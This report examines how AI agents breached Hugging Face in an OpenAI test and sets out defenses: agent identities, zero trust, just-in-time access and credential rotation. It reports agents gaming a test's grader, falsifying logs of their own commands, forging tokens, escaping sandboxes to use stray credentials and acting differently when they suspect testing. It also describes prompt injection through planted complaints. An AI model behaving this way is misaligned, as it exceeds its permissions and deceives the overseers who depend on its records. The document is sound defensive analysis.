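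OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the estimate was made in hindsight. An alert reached responders on June 27, and they let the test continue. The new rule that responders must pause a test unless they can rule out a problem is therefore probably more important than the improved monitoring. The plan covers recovery in much less detail. It specifies who may approve restoring systems, but sets no target for how quickly OpenAI should be able to replace its credentials or rebuild a cluster.

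METR and Redwood Research add little on how OpenAI handled the incident, because their work did not cover its investigation process or remediation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They found that around 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, many after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated grading worked so they could trick it, which is the same kind of specification gaming as the gym-booking assistant's, on a far larger scale.

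*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate, a harsher conclusion than the company draws in its own report. METR has since asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If they are right, companies will have to rely more on their ability to recover from incidents.

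The Cloud Security Alliance's checklist for security chiefs covers recovery. It gives them a week to reduce the number of credentials that never expire, a month to test rapid recovery from clean images, and a quarter to rehearse an attack by agents, including the case in which an AI model refuses to help with the forensics.

### How an ordinary deployment differs

This is one case, and most of the evidence comes from two companies with reputations to protect. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that its commercial products use, to measure the models' capabilities. In its later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The intrusion is therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial agent would behave like this, though it is more useful for judging how much work a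 capable intruder can cause, whether an agent or a person using one.

The agents also refrained from destructive actions. AuthMind notes that they sent destructive commands to the cloud provider in a trial mode, which checks whether a command would succeed without carrying it out. Neither company had to restore large amounts of lost data, so the case didn't test their backups. Hugging Face's disclosure also doesn't give the number of hours its rebuild took.

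Nobody had given these agents permission to enter Hugging Face. They spent half a day acquiring the kind of authority that an agent with broad permissions would have from the start, and that agent's commands would look legitimate. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out, and OpenAI, which could have stopped them at any time, didn't know they were there. An ordinary company that runs an agent on its own servers is in a better position than either, because it knows the agent is there and can switch it off. The closest example is July 19, when OpenAI owned both the agents and the systems under attack, and it still took five and a half hours from the first alert to start stopping them.

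## Separate, narrow identities for agents and the practice of zero trust

Accounts with narrow permissions limited what the intruding agents could do at Hugging Face, and an organization can give its own agents such accounts before an incident. These accounts work best within zero trust, a security design that checks each request individually and trusts no network location by default.

### One request from start to finish

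Suppose an engineer at the ferry company asks the agent to delete "staging-7", a disk that no server uses any more. Until now, the agent would have sent the command with the administrator's key. With its own identity, it first has to prove which program it is.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving workloads (running programs) identities that other systems can verify cryptographically. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the standards that NIST may apply to agents, along with SPIRE, the software that implements it. SPIRE runs a helper program on each server. The helper proves which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed. When the ferry agent requests an identity, the helper looks up facts that the operating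 system can confirm, such as the agent's user account and container image, instead of asking for a password. SPIRE compares these facts with a register of known workloads. If they match, the agent receives a certificate in a name such as "agents/storage-cleaner". The certificate lasts an hour by default, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

This works without anyone storing a long-lived key in a file, so another agent can't find one there, as the agent at PocketOS did. But the certificate proves only which program is running. An agent that has just read malicious instructions in a passenger's complaint is still the same program on the same server, so it gets the same certificate.

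The agent also needs authority from the engineer. OAuth is the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password, and an extension called token exchange covers programs that act for somebody else. The agent sends the company's authorization server two tokens, one from the engineer's login and one of its own. The server returns a third, which identifies the engineer as the person being acted for and the agent as the actor. This token works only for deletion at the storage service and expires after ten minutes. Token exchange allows both this arrangement, called delegation, and impersonation, in which the agent gets a token that looks just like the engineer's own, so nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted.

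A careful server grants only what the engineer, the agent and the task all permit:

P(token) = P(engineer) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

Token exchange doesn't enforce this formula, so the company has to configure it. The company may also have to work around the limits of ordinary OAuth scopes, which are short labels. A label such as "delete disks" would cover every disk. The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a request name a single disk, if the storage service supports it.

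The agent now sends the deletion command to a gateway in front of the cloud provider's interface. The gateway is the enforcement point, which allows or blocks the request based on the decision of a separate policy service. The policy service checks that the register still lists the agent, that the token is valid and covers staging-7, and that the disk is unattached. It can also apply rules unrelated to the token, such as a freeze on all changes. At Replit, Lemkin's freeze existed only as text that the agent could disregard, whereas a policy service applying the freeze would have rejected the command.

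If the policy service approves the command, the gateway forwards it using a cloud credential that the agent never sees. This protects the company only if the agent has no other route, such as the older interface that let the PocketOS agent avoid Railway's delay.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends making a fresh access decision for each request. In its example of what can happen otherwise, a customer-support agent receives broad approval at start-up and keeps relying on it after an attacker compromises a scheduling tool the agent uses. The attacker gets into account management and from there into billing and refunds. If each request needs a fresh decision, staff who become suspicious can cut the agent off at once, even if its token has minutes left before it expires.

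Finally, the gateway logs the command, the decision, the agent and the engineer. The Australian guide advises denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to review any request to delete them before it goes ahead. This is sensible, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of their own commands. Even an accurate log leaves some doubt about responsibility, because an engineer who asks an agent to tidy up the storage hasn't chosen each deletion. Booth and colleagues have asked industry, among other questions, how to bind an agent's actions to a person's authorization.

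Agents that start other agents make this harder. Token exchange can record the whole chain, but access decisions must consider only the person and the current actor. Earlier actors are recorded only for information. To stop its mailbox agent from deleting disks through the storage agent, the ferry company therefore has to make the authorization server refuse to issue the token. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organizations to prohibit delegation that has no expiry time and no record of who granted what.

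### An employee's account, a shared account or its own

Setting all this up takes work, and lending the agent an existing account is much quicker. To compare the options, suppose the ferry company has 200 things that somebody could delete: 14 databases, seven nightly backups of each (98), 28 servers and 60 disks, 12 of which are unattached.

| Account the agent uses | Databases | Backups | Servers | Disks | Total it could delete | Who appears in the log |
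|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's administrator account | 14 | 98 | 28 | 60 | 200 | The engineer |
| A service account shared by four programs | 6 | 0 | 28 | 60 | 94 | The account, but not which program |
| Its own identity, limited to unattached disks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | The agent |
| Its own identity with a token for one task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The agent and the engineer |

The shared account is broad because it must have every permission that any of the four programs needs. One program resets six test databases, so all four can delete them. The account is also difficult to shut off when one program causes a problem, because revoking the credential stops the other three too.

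An agent with its own identity could still delete the wrong disk. The totals also give a disk of old log files the same weight as the live bookings, so a company doing this count itself should weight each resource by the harm its loss would cause.

The totals also hold only if the agent can't change permissions. If it could edit its own role, it could move from 12 to 200 with one extra command. The Australian guide therefore says that agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

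Separate identities have to be kept up to date. The guide calls for staff to regularly compare a register of agents with the agents actually running, and for systems to refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, could also manage agents' accounts. Without something like it, an agent that the company has retired may still have a working account with a supplier months later.

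A private register doesn't help other companies tell whose agent is contacting them. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose persistent, cryptographically verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with operators of critical infrastructure. The identifier would stay the same while the credentials behind it expire and change, so operators could follow one agent's activity over time. Agents without an identifier would stand out, including those of criminals, who are unlikely to register them. They urge governments and standards bodies to agree on a common format before incompatible commercial ones become entrenched.

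### Just-in-time access

Even a narrow permission is a risk while nobody is using it. With just-in-time access, the ferry agent normally has no permission to delete anything. It requests permission for a particular task, a rule or a person approves the request, and the permission expires when the task ends or the time runs out. If the agent deletes disks for ten minutes a day, it holds the permission for 0.7% of the day, so someone who hijacks it at a random moment will probably only be able to read.

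This does not prevent a mistake within those ten minutes, when the agent has exactly the permission it needs to delete the wrong disk. The approval step may not help much either if it relies on people. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The 97% that the company reported for the same product is no more encouraging. An organization would do better to let rules handle routine requests and ask a person only about rare ones, such as deleting a database, which are unusual enough to get proper attention.

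Anthropic says that in May 2025 it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that a year later such access was routine. It says that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents get more access. Narrow identities and just-in-time access limit that damage.

### The principles of zero trust

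In an older company network, a firewall inspects traffic from outside, while programs inside can often reach each other freely. An agent running on one of the company's servers is already inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose and colleagues, 2020), usually known by its number, SP 800-207, gives seven principles for a network without such a trusted interior:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
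2. All communication needs protection, wherever on the network it starts.
3. Access covers one resource for one session.
4. A changing policy determines access, based on the identity of the requester, the state of the program and device, and sometimes their behavior.
5. The organization monitors the condition of all its equipment.
6. Authentication and authorization come before every access, and the organization enforces them strictly.
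7. The organization collects as much information as it can about its systems and uses it to improve security.

In SP 800-207's terms, the gateway in the ferry example is a policy enforcement point and the policy service is a policy decision point. A person might spend a morning's session reading documents, but an agent that issues a command every ten seconds issues 60 in a ten-minute session. The Australian guide's rule of one decision per request therefore suits agents better than the older rule of one per session.

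SP 800-207 also warns that an attacker could get software agents that help run a network's security to do things the attacker has no right to do. These agents often prove their identity by weaker means than people do, such as a plain key. NIST published the document in 2020, well before companies gave language models administrative tools.

### Evidence on adoption and effect

There is much better public evidence on the adoption of zero trust than on its effect. In January 2022 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to meet a set of zero trust goals by the end of September 2024. The Defense Department gave itself until the end of September 2027 to reach its "target level", which consists of 91 activities. In April 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies had fully completed 49 of the 55 leadership and oversight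 requirements in the 2021 executive order behind the federal effort. Those requirements mostly concern guidance, plans and reports, so an agency could complete all of them and still have an old service account with administrator rights everywhere.

The National Security Agency began publishing detailed zero trust implementation guidelines in January 2026, with a primer and a volume on the "discovery phase", in which an organization identifies its users, devices, programs and data. This is a reasonable place to start, because an organization can't write narrow permissions for an agent without knowing what is on its network. The guidelines give instructions, but no measurements of whether organizations that follow them suffer less damage.

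Surveys give larger numbers that are harder to interpret. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 303 security leaders in late 2023 and found that 63% of their organizations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy. In most of those organizations, it covered half of their systems or less. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2021* put the average cost of a breach at $3.28 million for organizations with mature zero trust and $5.04 million for those without it. IBM sells security products and, more importantly, companies with mature zero trust probably also have more staff, newer systems and better backups. The comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of zero trust.

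Some studies use records of actual attacks, but they cover single controls. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Clients with controls on privileged accounts were about a third as likely to have an incident. This evidence is closer to the question of narrow identities, and a broker has less reason than a security vendor to favor one product. Here too, though, the companies with these controls may differ from the rest in other ways. Meyer and colleagues (2023), most of them at Microsoft, examined accounts on Microsoft's login service and estimated that a second login factor cut the risk of compromise by more than 99%. An agent can't confirm a login on a phone. The nearest equivalent for an agent is SPIRE's workload check, and there appears to be no comparable study of it.

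The case for narrow agent identities rests mostly on how they work and on individual incidents. The mechanism is simple enough to trust for the most important claim here, that an account can't delete what it has no permission to delete. The evidence doesn't support any particular percentage by which zero trust would reduce agent accidents.

### When every check passes

Suppose an accountant detached staging-7 last week to keep last year's ledgers safe, and the engineer doesn't know this. The agent proves its identity, receives a valid token for staging-7 and sends the command. The policy service approves it, and the ledgers are deleted even though every part of the system worked as intended.

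Identity checks can't catch this error, because the agent is correctly identified and authorized. But a policy can also include rules about the disk, such as blocking the deletion of any disk written to within the past 30 days, or cap deletions at five an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rate limits of this kind. A cap of five would not have saved the accountant's disk, though it would have almost immediately stopped the September run that deleted 48,218 files if the agent's file operations had gone through a gateway, which they usually don't on a developer's own machine.

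### The confused deputy

An authorized agent can also use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. In the article's example, a company let users run a compiler that could write usage statistics to a system folder, which also held the company's billing records. A user with no right to change them told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler used the authority the company had given it to carry out the request, and overwrote the billing records.

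Agents are more exposed to this than compilers because anyone whose text they read can try to give them instructions. In one of the Australian guide's examples, an agent installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the IT group allowed to delete logs. In another example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments.

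Delegation works well against the request to delete the firewall logs. If the patching agent has to act with a token that grants only the rights it shares with the requester, P(insider) replaces P(engineer) in the formula. The deletion then fails, because the insider has no right to delete logs.

It protects less well against planted text. When the ferry agent reads the passenger's complaint, it is tracing a fault for an engineer who may well have the right to export the customer list. If the agent has that right too, only the limits of the task would block the export, so the protection depends on how well somebody has written P(task).

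### Permissions that are dangerous together

Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous in combination. An agent can leak customer records only if it can both read them and send data out. If an agent can do both and also reads complaints from strangers, a single instruction planted in a complaint can cause it to send the customer list to a thief. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination of private data, untrusted text and outside communication the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The Australian guide warns that agents may also chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, so that a small error becomes a large one.

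Reviewers usually approve permissions one by one, but there are far more combinations than permissions. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody will review all of them by hand.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises using separate agents for different functions, with strict controls where one hands work to another. The ferry company could let one agent read complaints and file a short fault report in a fixed format, and let a second agent, which never sees the complaints, repair the servers. The format has to be narrow because a free-text field could carry a planted instruction to the second agent.

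Permissions can also change while the agent works. Once the agent has opened the customer records, the policy service could withdraw the agent's internet access for the rest of the task. Next Generation Access Control, another of the standards that Booth and colleagues list, supports event-triggered policy updates. The company still has to decide in advance which data should trigger the change, which is easier for a customer database than for a folder of assorted documents.

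### Writing a policy for each task

Narrow permissions are hard to write because nobody knows in advance everything a task will require. This is why the ferry engineer gave up and used the administrator account. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the access it needs, when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Organizations struggled with this before they used agents. In 2022 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 680,000 identities in its clients' cloud accounts and found that 99% had permissions they hadn't used for 60 days.

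A common way to narrow an account's permissions is to record which ones it uses for a few months and then remove the rest. That works for a program that repeats the same steps. But an agent would lose the permission for a database restore that happens once a year, and the agent or its owner would discover this during an emergency.

Researchers have begun to generate a new policy for each request instead. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for a single task and ordinary software to check each of the agent's actions against them. If an engineer asks the agent to remove disks that no server has used since June, the policy might let it list all disks and delete those that are unattached, have a last-used date before June 1 and lack the label "keep". It would refuse everything else, including any export of customer data. The model that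 writes the rules sees only trusted material, such as the engineer's request, so an instruction planted in a complaint can't loosen them. *Progent* (Shi et al., 2025) takes a similar approach, adding a small language for writing the rules and letting them change as the task goes on.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further with CaMeL, a system that controls how data moves. One model turns the user's request into a short program before either model reads any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address. The system tracks where each value came from and checks this before every action, so it could refuse to send customer records to an address that came from a complaint. On AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of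 the tasks with a guarantee that its policies held, while the same kind of agent without the defense completed 84%.

The agent therefore fails about seven more tasks in every 100, which many companies would accept if it can delete databases. But people will want to get around even these failures, and the quickest way is to widen the permission. The guarantee also depends on the policies, because CaMeL will enforce a rule even if it allows too much. A generated policy can contain the same misunderstanding as the agent's plan. A model that mistakes "tickets-old" for an unused database, for example, might write a rule permitting its deletion. So a generated policy should only add restrictions to fixed limits that people have written, such as a ban on deleting any database.

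### Credentials within reach

All of this assumes that the agent uses only the credential it was given, but the agents at PocketOS, Hugging Face and OpenAI used other credentials they found.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested how often Anthropic's models reach outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can access. The models received routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something left outside it that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

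Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside the weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to company figures reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The first two rates are much lower than a fifth to a third, probably because they count only improper use of what the model found, not every step outside the sandbox. The figures should be relevant to ordinary customers too, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos and the widely available Fable as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

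The scenarios were meant to be tempting, so 3.1% isn't the rate to expect in daily work. The figure could also be too low, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

Still, if 50 agents each found a stray credential in circumstances like these, one or two would use it at a rate of 3.1%, and about 20 would at the rate of Mythos 5, with the same sandbox and credentials. A company that relies on its agents to leave stray credentials alone can therefore change its risk more than tenfold by switching models, without changing any permissions.

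Instructions and monitoring can reduce the problem. O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96% with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. In the best case, this would bring a rate of one third down to a little over 1%, whereas removing a key from the agent's environment prevents the agent from using it at all.

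An organization should therefore count every credential an agent can reach as one it has granted to the agent. If the ferry agent's server holds a forgotten file with the administrator's key, every total in the table is 200, however narrow the agent's own identity. Before giving the agent any permission, staff should search its machine, its code repositories and the shared folders it can open, and remove any keys they find. They should also replace those keys, in case an agent or an intruder has already copied them.

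## Replacing every credential quickly

Replacing one stray key takes a few minutes, but after an intrusion, an organization may have to replace thousands without knowing which ones the intruder copied. Mass rotation can fail if staff replace credentials in the wrong order or overlook one that still works, and companies that sell security products have made both mistakes.

### The steps in order

Suppose a thief copies the files on the ferry company's build server, the machine that tests and installs its software. One file contains the password for the bookings database. To replace it, staff need to take six steps:

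1. List every credential the thief could have read.
2. Find out which services use each one. The ticket site uses this password, and so do the nightly backup and an old sales report.
3. Create a new password.
4. Give it to all three services and check that they still work.
5. Revoke the old password.
6. Try to log in with the old password and confirm that the database refuses it.

The first two steps are usually the hardest, because credentials spread. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, examined data from thousands of infected computers and found that each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine. About 28% of the leaks that GitGuardian recorded inside organizations in 2025 occurred only outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack. GitHub warns its users that a password deleted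 from code remains readable in the code's history, so staff also have to revoke and replace it.

Staff may be tempted to skip the last step, which is to try the old credential and confirm that the login fails. Only this test proves that the old credential has stopped working. After its 2023 breach, the software-building service CircleCI added a date field so customers could check that they had replaced a stored credential, but the date only confirms that the new value is in place.

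Both passwords work between steps 3 and 5. This overlap prevents an outage during routine maintenance, but during an intrusion it also gives the intruder time to read the new password.

### Removing the intruder first

This may have happened to Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, attackers took a privileged token from the project's automated build system in late February 2026. The team rotated its credentials on March 1, but some of the old ones still worked. On March 19 the attackers published a version of Trivy that stole credentials from the machines running it. The team contained this in about three hours, but three days later the attackers published more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

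OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, offers another explanation for the attackers' return. The team spread the first rotation over a few days instead of revoking everything at once, so the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. The entry presents this only as a possibility, and leftover credentials would be enough to explain it. Anyone outside Aqua who might have run the malicious version also had to rotate their own credentials.

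The safer order is to disable the intruder's accounts, block the route the intruder used to get in and replace any machine the intruder may control. Staff then create the new credentials on a machine the intruder has never reached. If the intruder is the company's own agent, staff stop it before taking these steps.

### Credentials that produce other credentials

An identity service checks logins and issues tokens for a company's other systems. An intruder with administrator rights over it can create a new account and read each new password as staff store it. A stolen signing key is just as dangerous, because its holder can forge tokens, as OpenAI's agents did on July 19. A mass rotation therefore starts with the identity service's administrator credentials and the signing keys.

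Criminals already use these methods. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes an open-source system whose AI agents carry out intrusions. Its users have forged an administrator token with unrotated keys and added their own credentials to apps that victims already trusted. Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers increasingly target cloud identities and the control plane instead of individual devices. One group used ordinary cloud administration features to reach the vaults where organizations keep their keys.

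Some systems need two resets. ARTEX users have stolen the key of "krbtgt", a hidden account in Active Directory, the Microsoft software that manages logins on many company networks. Active Directory uses this key to protect the tickets that show a user has logged in. It keeps both the current key and the previous one, so that a change doesn't invalidate everybody's tickets. The stolen key therefore still works after one reset, and only a second reset makes it useless. In routine maintenance, staff wait at least ten hours, the default lifetime of a ticket, between resets. During an intrusion, they may do both resets at once and accept that people and programs will have to log in again.

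Credentials for cloud administrator accounts, deployment pipelines and backup systems should come next, since an intruder can use them to destroy the means of recovery. A key that only gives read access to the weather forecast for the ferry timetable can be replaced later.

### How long a stolen credential stays useful

A stolen credential works until it expires or somebody revokes it, whichever happens first:

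E = min(L, D + R)

E is how long the thief can use the credential, and L is the time that was left until it expired when it was stolen. D is the time from theft to detection, and R is the time from detection to revocation.

The median detection time in Mandiant's investigations was 14 days. If the ferry company takes that long to notice a theft and two more days to revoke the key, the thief can use a key that never expires for 16 days, but a key with an hour left for only that hour. Cutting revocation from two days to two hours would still leave the permanent key exposed for more than 14 days, so fast revocation achieves little on its own when detection is slow.

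A leak at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, shows the same imbalance. According to Krebs on Security's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026), a contractor published dozens of the agency's credentials on GitHub, including administrator keys for its Amazon cloud servers. They stayed public for almost six months. After the warning in May 2026, CISA took more than 48 hours to invalidate the Amazon keys, which was only about 1% of the total exposure. It said its connections with federal and industry partners had slowed the work, and advised others to maintain "well-tested key management capabilities".

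The formula applies only when the thief has just a copy of the credential. An intruder who still controls the identity can renew the credential, so a short lifetime doesn't end the access. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) summarizes research by the security firm Huntress on attackers who hijacked 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organizations. The attackers registered at least 48 devices of their own and replaced the second login factor at several organizations. A password reset doesn't remove those devices, so staff have to find and delete them separately.

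### Slow owners and fast thieves

GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for credentials and checks whether they work. It counted 28.65 million new ones in 2025. In January 2026 it retested the credentials it had previously confirmed as valid, and 64% of those from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Judging by these figures, most owners never revoke a leaked credential, and most of those who do revoke it within about a year.

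These figures probably overstate the problem in well-run organizations. Public GitHub includes student projects and abandoned experiments whose keys protect little, and GitGuardian benefits from making leaks look alarming. But companies don't always respond to warnings either. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian emailed 600 organizations whose leaked private keys matched web certificates, and fewer than 10% replied. The certificates became invalid only when the authorities that issued them revoked them.

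Attackers have become much faster. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes criminals who used ARTEX to search GitHub for app credentials, which agents then used inside the victims' organizations. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), which GitGuardian sponsored, reports that in one case Microsoft investigated, the agent was copying data from a victim's key vault five minutes after it began searching. The credential may have been public for much longer, since the five minutes run from the start of the search.

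Other intrusions took hours or days but were larger. The FBI says some ARTEX users went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. According to Google research covered in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), a criminal group used a team of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in less than six hours. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that lasted ten days. These are presumably among the fastest and largest attacks, because slow, unsuccessful attacks rarely make the news.

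No team can reliably rotate credentials fast enough to stop a theft that takes five minutes. Narrow permissions and short credential lifetimes have to limit what the intruder can do in that time. Rotation then limits how long the intruder keeps access.

### Five thousand credentials

A medium-sized company might have 5,000 credentials to replace. If each takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 1,667 hours. Ten people would need about a week working around the clock, or just over four weeks working 40 hours a week each.

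If software replaces 95% of the credentials, the same ten people could replace the remaining 250 in about 8 hours. The automated part may take longer than that if a supplier limits how many requests the software can send.

Completeness is harder to achieve than speed. If the team misses one credential in a thousand, about five of the 5,000 survive. The chance that it misses none is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.7%

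To have a 95% chance of missing no credentials, the team would need a miss rate of about one in 100,000. The calculation assumes misses are independent, but real misses tend to cluster. A team that forgets one supplier may overlook all forty credentials it shares with that supplier.

In October 2023 an intruder stole a set of credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, from Okta, which manages Cloudflare's logins. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff meant to replace all of them but left out one token and three service accounts "out of thousands", because they wrongly believed that nothing used those four. Four out of thousands is roughly the miss rate in the example.

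In mid-November the intruder used two of the four credentials to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. The intruder read pages about replacing secrets and about the response to the Okta theft, and made an extra account in case staff disabled the first one. Staff received an alert on November 23. They disabled the stolen service account 35 minutes later and the extra account 48 minutes after that. But the intruder had also installed a remote-access program and remained active until the next morning.

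Prince and colleagues write that much of Cloudflare's technical staff then worked on a single clean-up project from November 27 to January 5. The staff replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all, and reimaged and rebooted every machine in the company's global network. They found no sign that the intruder had reached that network or customer data, and Prince and colleagues credit Cloudflare's zero trust controls for this.

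The four omissions would have been easy to avoid. Revoking an unused credential breaks nothing, so staff who believe a credential is unused have reason to delete it immediately. If they are wrong, a service stops working and they learn about a connection they hadn't mapped.

### When a supplier loses the keys

An organization that gives a supplier its credentials often depends on that supplier to notice if they are stolen. Cloudflare detected the misuse of its Okta access more than 24 hours before Okta told it, but most customers are unlikely to notice so quickly.

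CircleCI builds and tests software for other companies, so it stores the keys their programs need. On December 22, 2022, an intruder used malware on an engineer's laptop to copy many of those keys. CircleCI stored them encrypted, but the intruder had also taken the encryption keys from a running program. One customer had planted a decoy Amazon key among its credentials, and it set off an alert on December 27, according to *Supply chain security incident at CircleCI* (Moisset, 2023). On January 4, eight days after the alert, CircleCI told all its customers to replace their credentials. A decoy key costs almost nothing and can considerably shorten the time it takes to detect a theft.

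CircleCI began replacing its customers' GitHub tokens on December 31, before it knew how the intruder had got in, and didn't shut off the engineer's access until January 4. This was the wrong order, although CircleCI recorded no intruder activity after December 22. It didn't finish replacing the GitHub tokens until January 7, even though GitHub had agreed to raise its limit on automated requests. Replacing the tokens for Bitbucket, another code-hosting service, took 3 hours and 35 minutes with help from its owner, Atlassian.

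CircleCI's customers had more to do. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) describes how the operators of its shared cloud platform found that teams had shared service accounts between projects, which widened the exposure, and decided to replace every secret on the platform. They started with the service accounts, then replaced the Amazon keys, beginning with the projects that had used CircleCI. Next they gave the teams instructions for the remaining secrets and cleaned up keys that no code managed. The work took about four weeks.

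In the Salesloft Drift case, a supplier could revoke the stolen tokens centrally. Customers of Drift, a sales chatbot, had authorized it to read their records in Salesforce, a customer database service. Thieves used the tokens to copy those records from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number of affected customers at up to 700. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked all the Drift tokens on August 20, according to a timeline from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial center.

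That ended the use of those tokens, but the thieves had searched the copied records for Amazon keys, passwords and other credentials. Customers had to replace those themselves. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's August 20 notice didn't mention any stolen tokens, and that Google's public warning came six days later. The theft extended beyond Salesforce. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reported that by August 29, Google was advising customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Wiz, a cloud-security company, adds that thieves had already opened a few Google mailboxes on August 9.

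### Worms that collect credentials

The Shai-Hulud worms of 2025 stole credentials from programmers' computers and build servers. They spread through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. When someone installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for credentials. If it found one for npm, it could publish infected versions of the victim's packages.

GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the data the second worm had collected from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of them still worked at the time of the analysis. Automated build servers, which often hold credentials that a whole team depends on, made up 59% of the machines. Replacing credentials before removing the malware would have exposed the new ones to the worm.

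Programmers' own AI tools can make it easier for attackers to find secrets. According to Microsoft, malware called "s1ngularity" hijacked AI tools already installed on victims' computers to look for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims.

### How long real rotations took

| Rotation | Time | What slowed it or went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CircleCI, Bitbucket tokens | 3 hours 35 minutes | Nothing reported |
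| CISA, leaked Amazon keys | More than 48 hours | Connections with other organizations |
| Trivy, first rotation | A few days | Some old credentials still worked |
| CircleCI, GitHub tokens | Just over 7 days | Limits on automated requests |
| Ministry of Justice, whole platform | About 4 weeks | Shared accounts and unclear exposure |
| Cloudflare, over 5,000 credentials | Part of a project of nearly 6 weeks | An earlier rotation had missed four |

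The times can't be used to rank these organizations, because most don't say how many credentials they replaced. But in the two CircleCI rows, the same company replaced the same kind of credential with two suppliers, and one job took nearly fifty times as long as the other. An organization therefore can't estimate its rotation time from its own tools and staff alone.

### Outages caused by rotation

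GitGuardian, which sells a remedy, says teams leave leaked credentials in place because replacing them could cause outages. The fear is reasonable. If one replacement in 500 breaks something, replacing 5,000 credentials will break about ten things. Those will probably be the scripts and connections that nobody has documented, which also take longest to repair. There seems to be no good public data on how often replacing a credential breaks something.

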